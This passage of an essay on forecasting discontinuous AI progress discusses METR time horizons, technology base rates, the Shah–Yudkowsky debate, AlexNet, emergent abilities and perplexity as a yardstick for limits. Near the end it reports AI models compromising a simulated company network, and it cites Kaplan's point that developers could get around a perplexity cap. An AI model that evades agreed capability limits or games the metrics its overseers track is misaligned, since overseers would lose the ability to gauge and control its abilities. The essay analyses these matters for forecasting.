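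Ge and colleagues also fitted a model with two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for reasoning, which multiplies that ability. This version stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough. METR's November results show no sign of levelling off, though they came only about four months after the predicted date. The exception for breakthroughs also makes the model hard to refute, because its defenders could attribute any further growth to a new breakthrough.

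The time horizon may not be an even scale either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A small improvement could raise a model's time horizon from 2 minutes to 30, nearly four doublings, which would look like more than two years of progress at the old pace. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long people take could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

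None of these corrections would make a ten-year discontinuity achievable at the current pace. An alternative is to compare each advance with the usual step size in its field. Grace listed the distribution of step sizes as a question still to investigate, and suggested that it could help estimate the chance of rare large steps. By this measure, a model that raised the time horizon a hundredfold in a single release would clearly stand out from its predecessors. Measured in years, it would be about two years ahead of trend, so AI Impacts would not count it.

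## Carrying the rate over to AI

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

AI Impacts studied trends that somebody already suspected of jumping, so a forecaster who wants a starting probability for AI needs a less selected sample. Nuño Sempere tried to provide one with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had a discontinuity. Nineteen seemed to have one, 13 might have, and 18 probably did not. He judged the discontinuity to be big in 12 of the 50 technologies (24%), including printing, aluminium, radar and nuclear weapons.

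This method allows for jumps that left poor records, but it depends heavily on one person's impressions. Sempere guessed that a third of the 12 would count as large and robust if somebody studied them as thoroughly as AI Impacts studied its cases. That would be 4 technologies in 50, or 8%.

A contributor to AI Impacts' project pointed out in the discussion that Sempere had in effect estimated the share of technologies that become strong candidates for a jump, and that AI Impacts' 32% applies to those candidates. Multiplying 24% by 32% gives about 8% again. The samples had eight technologies in common. Sempere had marked seven of these as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three of those seven. Using three in seven instead of 32% raises the result to about 10%, but seven cases are too few to choose between the two estimates.

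Sempere raised the figure to about 30% for AI, perhaps because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, "was maybe a discontinuity". Commenters disputed this because GPT-3 had predicted text about as well as the trend from earlier models implied. Sempere acknowledged using no particular method for the adjustment, so the sample supports 8% or 10% but not 30%.

These figures also cover a technology's whole history, while the worry is about a jump at one point, when AI reaches roughly human-level ability. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought 24% was reasonable for a big jump at some time in a field's history. He expected a much lower chance at that point, because people had worked on AI for about 60 years and had probably already found many of the easy gains. Shah also knew of nothing about AI that should cause a jump, the way new physics had for the bomb, and thought the jump people fear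 would be far larger than most of Sempere's.

Shah doubted several of the 12 cases too, though he accepted printing. The use of petroleum rose quickly, but that happens whenever people switch to a better product. Ford greatly sped up car production, but few people had been trying to do so before. The new type of transistor that Sempere counted was at first slower and less reliable than the existing type.

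AI Impacts' data allow a rough correction for the timing. In trends with at least one large robust jump, those jumps accounted for 38% of the progress. If 8% to 10% of technologies have such a jump, the chance of reaching a given level of progress during one is about 3% or 4%. This estimate assumes that AI is a typical technology and that human-level ability is no more likely than any other level to fall inside a jump. The 38% also comes from trends that people picked because they looked sudden, so the true figure could be lower.

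The critic who said that almost any development can look continuous with enough hindsight thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was almost useless for judging AI risk. The critic suggested asking instead whether a change was sudden for other large groups that had to make decisions, such as the Aztecs or Tokugawa Japan when they encountered large European ships. These ships had improved over centuries, but people who had no earlier contact with them saw all of that progress at once.

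Sempere replied that the sample did not smooth jumps away like this. Radar went through several increasingly good versions during the war but still counted as a big discontinuity, because it improved fast enough to make German submarines much less effective. That is a fair defence of the 24%, but the critic and AI Impacts are asking different questions, which can have different answers for AI. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, may have improved steadily inside the company, while the public saw only a few matches and a sudden victory over a champion.

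### Whether bridges and ships are evidence about AI

In 2021, several AI safety researchers debated whether to start from such a base rate at all. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, asked them to imagine an undiscovered algorithm that could reason as well as a human scientist without enormous computing power. Whether it exists is a fact about computation that doesn't affect the length of bridges, so the history of bridge lengths isn't evidence either way.

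Bensinger compared the problem to that of someone in 1800 who learns that new physics will one day make it possible to destroy a city with a single bomb. Even very uncertain physics would be more useful than the history of ship sizes for estimating how much more the bomb could destroy. Bensinger also argued that general intelligence had already transformed the world once, in humans, and compared someone who knows this but still worries about the base rate for all technologies to a bookshop customer who doubts the shop will have a certain book because most shops don't sell books.

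Yudkowsky agreed, and imagined an observer at the dawn of humanity who tries to predict what humans will do by measuring how much earlier adaptations helped animals survive in new climates. The measurements might be accurate, but they would not help with the prediction.

Shah answered that people can reasonably use a base rate without knowing why it holds. If a random sentence generator claims that Alice, a real but unknown American, has a fake skeleton hidden at home, it is reasonable to give that less than a 10% chance. Learning that Alice runs a haunted house every Halloween should raise the estimate a lot. For AI, Shah started at about 5% and saw no comparable detail that should raise it. Shah suspected that Yudkowsky thought it should be higher because he saw general intelligence as a different kind of thing from what neural networks do, and thought this explained much of their disagreement.

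The 5% is an assumption rather than a count. Shah supposed, for the sake of argument, that nuclear weapons were the one technology in twenty with some property, such as an immediate large impact on the world. The figure happens to be close to the rough 3% or 4% above, but it measures something else, because a technology can jump far ahead of its trend without having much impact.

Bensinger's argument works only if we know enough about general intelligence to replace the base rate. In the bomb example, the person in 1800 already knows that the weapon depends on new physics and can destroy a city. Nobody has equivalent knowledge about AI, and the main substitute is evidence from human evolution, which was not a search for scientific ability. Shah's argument works only if a common cause makes jumps rare in very different fields and human-level AI is a continuation of existing AI.

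Carl Shulman, who also took part, suggested that the common cause might be the number of people contributing ideas. When thousands or millions of people contribute, one discovery rarely outweighs all the others, and Shulman thought this had been true of computer science too. Shulman still expected progress to accelerate enormously once AI systems improved AI, but thought a huge leap from a single new algorithm at exactly the same time would be a separate and unlikely event.

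Cotra similarly took AI Impacts' data to show how often somebody finds an innovation that greatly improves a technology in which people are already investing heavily. On this reading, the rate can apply to AI even if AI and bridges have nothing else in common. But it applies only if people are already investing in the approach that will lead to human-level AI, and Cotra expected Yudkowsky to deny that. If most of the industry is working on the wrong approach, a small group with the right one could still make a large leap. Cotra's description also fits the data only in part, because many of AI Impacts' metrics were not the ones people were trying hardest to improve.

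The two sides compared AI to different points in the history of flight. Yudkowsky thought human-level AI would be like the Wright brothers' first flight, when a machine suddenly did what earlier ones could not. According to Cotra, Christiano thought AI had already had its first flight with systems such as AlexNet, which recognised images unusually well in 2012, and that the next stage would resemble the decades of investment that turned early planes into airliners.

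Korzekwa defended learning from history but saw two ways in which AI might not fit the historical pattern. An AI that changes the world may have no clear first version, which would make comparisons with the first versions of other inventions less useful. AI might also lag far behind what existing methods allow, as building heights often did. Korzekwa thought this lag unlikely because AI's dangerous abilities are worth much more to people than height.

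Five years of steady growth in time horizons fit Christiano's account well, but they are weak evidence against Yudkowsky's. Cotra had proposed a bet on whether a set of performance measures would depart from their trends. Yudkowsky also expected measurable trends to continue in the short run, partly because people work to raise whatever score they are tracking, so he doubted that he and Cotra could agree on terms. He thought people's own sense of how intelligent a system is would be harder to fool. The two sides therefore disagreed most about abilities that existing tests might not measure.

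### A jump on any metric that matters

AI Impacts' rates describe the chance of a jump on one metric, but AI progress can be measured on many. A commenter under Sempere's post argued that a jump on any strategically important metric would matter. GPT-3 might have been on trend at predicting text and still have jumped ahead of the trend at reasoning or writing code, though the commenter doubted that it had.

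If each of n metrics has a chance p of jumping, and the metrics are independent, then

chance of at least one jump = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With Shah's 5% as an example value of p, the chance rises quickly.

| Independent metrics | Chance that at least one jumps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

But AI metrics are not independent. Developers often improve many abilities at once by training a larger model on more data, so a model that is unusually good at mathematics is likely to be good at programming too. If twenty metrics fell into four groups, and the metrics in each group always jumped together, the chance of at least one jump would be 19% instead of 64%. If all twenty jumped together, it would be 5%. The ten events at the top of AI Impacts' *Cases of discontinuous technological progress* produced 14 large robust discontinuities, so historical jumps also overlapped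 to some extent.

The correction also applies to only some base rates. Sempere looked for a jump of any kind in each technology, and counted aluminium for its price, cars for their production speed and transistors for their small size. Sempere's 24% therefore already includes many metrics, and putting it into the formula would count them twice. AI Impacts' 32% of trends is a rate per metric, so the correction applies to it more directly.

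It is also unclear how many metrics are important enough to include. Shah expected individual abilities to appear suddenly, as arithmetic had in language models, but thought this mostly irrelevant to the larger question. The AI Impacts contributor would not worry about a jump in AI's ability to diagnose cancer but would worry about one in its ability to predict geopolitics. AI Impacts says a large discontinuity is arguably necessary for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and very few tests of AI measure anything close to such an advantage.

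### Chess and image recognition

AI Impacts studied two kinds of progress in AI itself. One was the ratings of the best chess programs, where it found no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was about four years' worth of progress, and it stood out because progress had otherwise been regular.

AlexNet was a more important advance. It won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, and persuaded many researchers to switch to neural networks. A program's answer counted as correct if the right label was among its first five guesses. The winners' error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4%. At the earlier pace of 2.4 percentage points a year, that improvement would have taken nearly four years. It took one, so the discontinuity was about three years.

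The contest had started only in 2010, so the baseline covered only those two years. One unusually good or bad winner in either year would have changed the result considerably. Using a straight line also made a ten-year discontinuity impossible. Even a program that never made a mistake would have gained only 25.8 points, which equals 10.75 years of progress, or 9.75 after subtracting the year that had passed. AI Impacts also tried the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, which have no such limit, and again found no ten-year discontinuity.

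AlexNet therefore didn't count as even a moderate jump, although it changed how people built AI. Its ImageNet score measured how well it labelled photographs, not how much further neural networks would improve or how many other tasks they would learn to do.

### Scores that jump and scores that rise smoothly

By 2022, researchers had described many "emergent" abilities of language models, which were absent in smaller models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way answers were scored often caused the sudden rise. Suppose a ten-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 95% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 60% of the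 time.

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from models in the GPT-3 family, giving partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden gains became smooth and fairly predictable. They also found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model ranked the right option first.

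Later work found that scoring does not explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tests, the models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, and then began to improve. This threshold remained when the researchers replaced pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones.

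Even when a smooth score exists, people may not see smooth progress, because developers release models in large steps. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The largest earlier language model, released only a few months before, had 17 billion. If an ability goes from poor to good somewhere within a tenfold increase in size, users see only the poor version and then the good one.

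A recent hacking test had a similarly abrupt result. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that these two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access, so the result does not show that they could break into a well-defended company.

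AI Impacts' method cannot express the size of this jump in years, because the success rate started at zero. A score that credited partial progress through the network might show that earlier models had been getting closer. That would help the institute forecast the next success, but a company whose network resembled the simulated one would still face a danger that the previous model had not posed.

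Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words. Perplexity improves gradually and rarely starts from zero, so it suits trend extrapolation. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested it as a yardstick for agreed limits on AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

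Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that limits on perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A developer could use this training to make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. Perplexity would then stay on trend even if the model's ability to do those tasks jumped.
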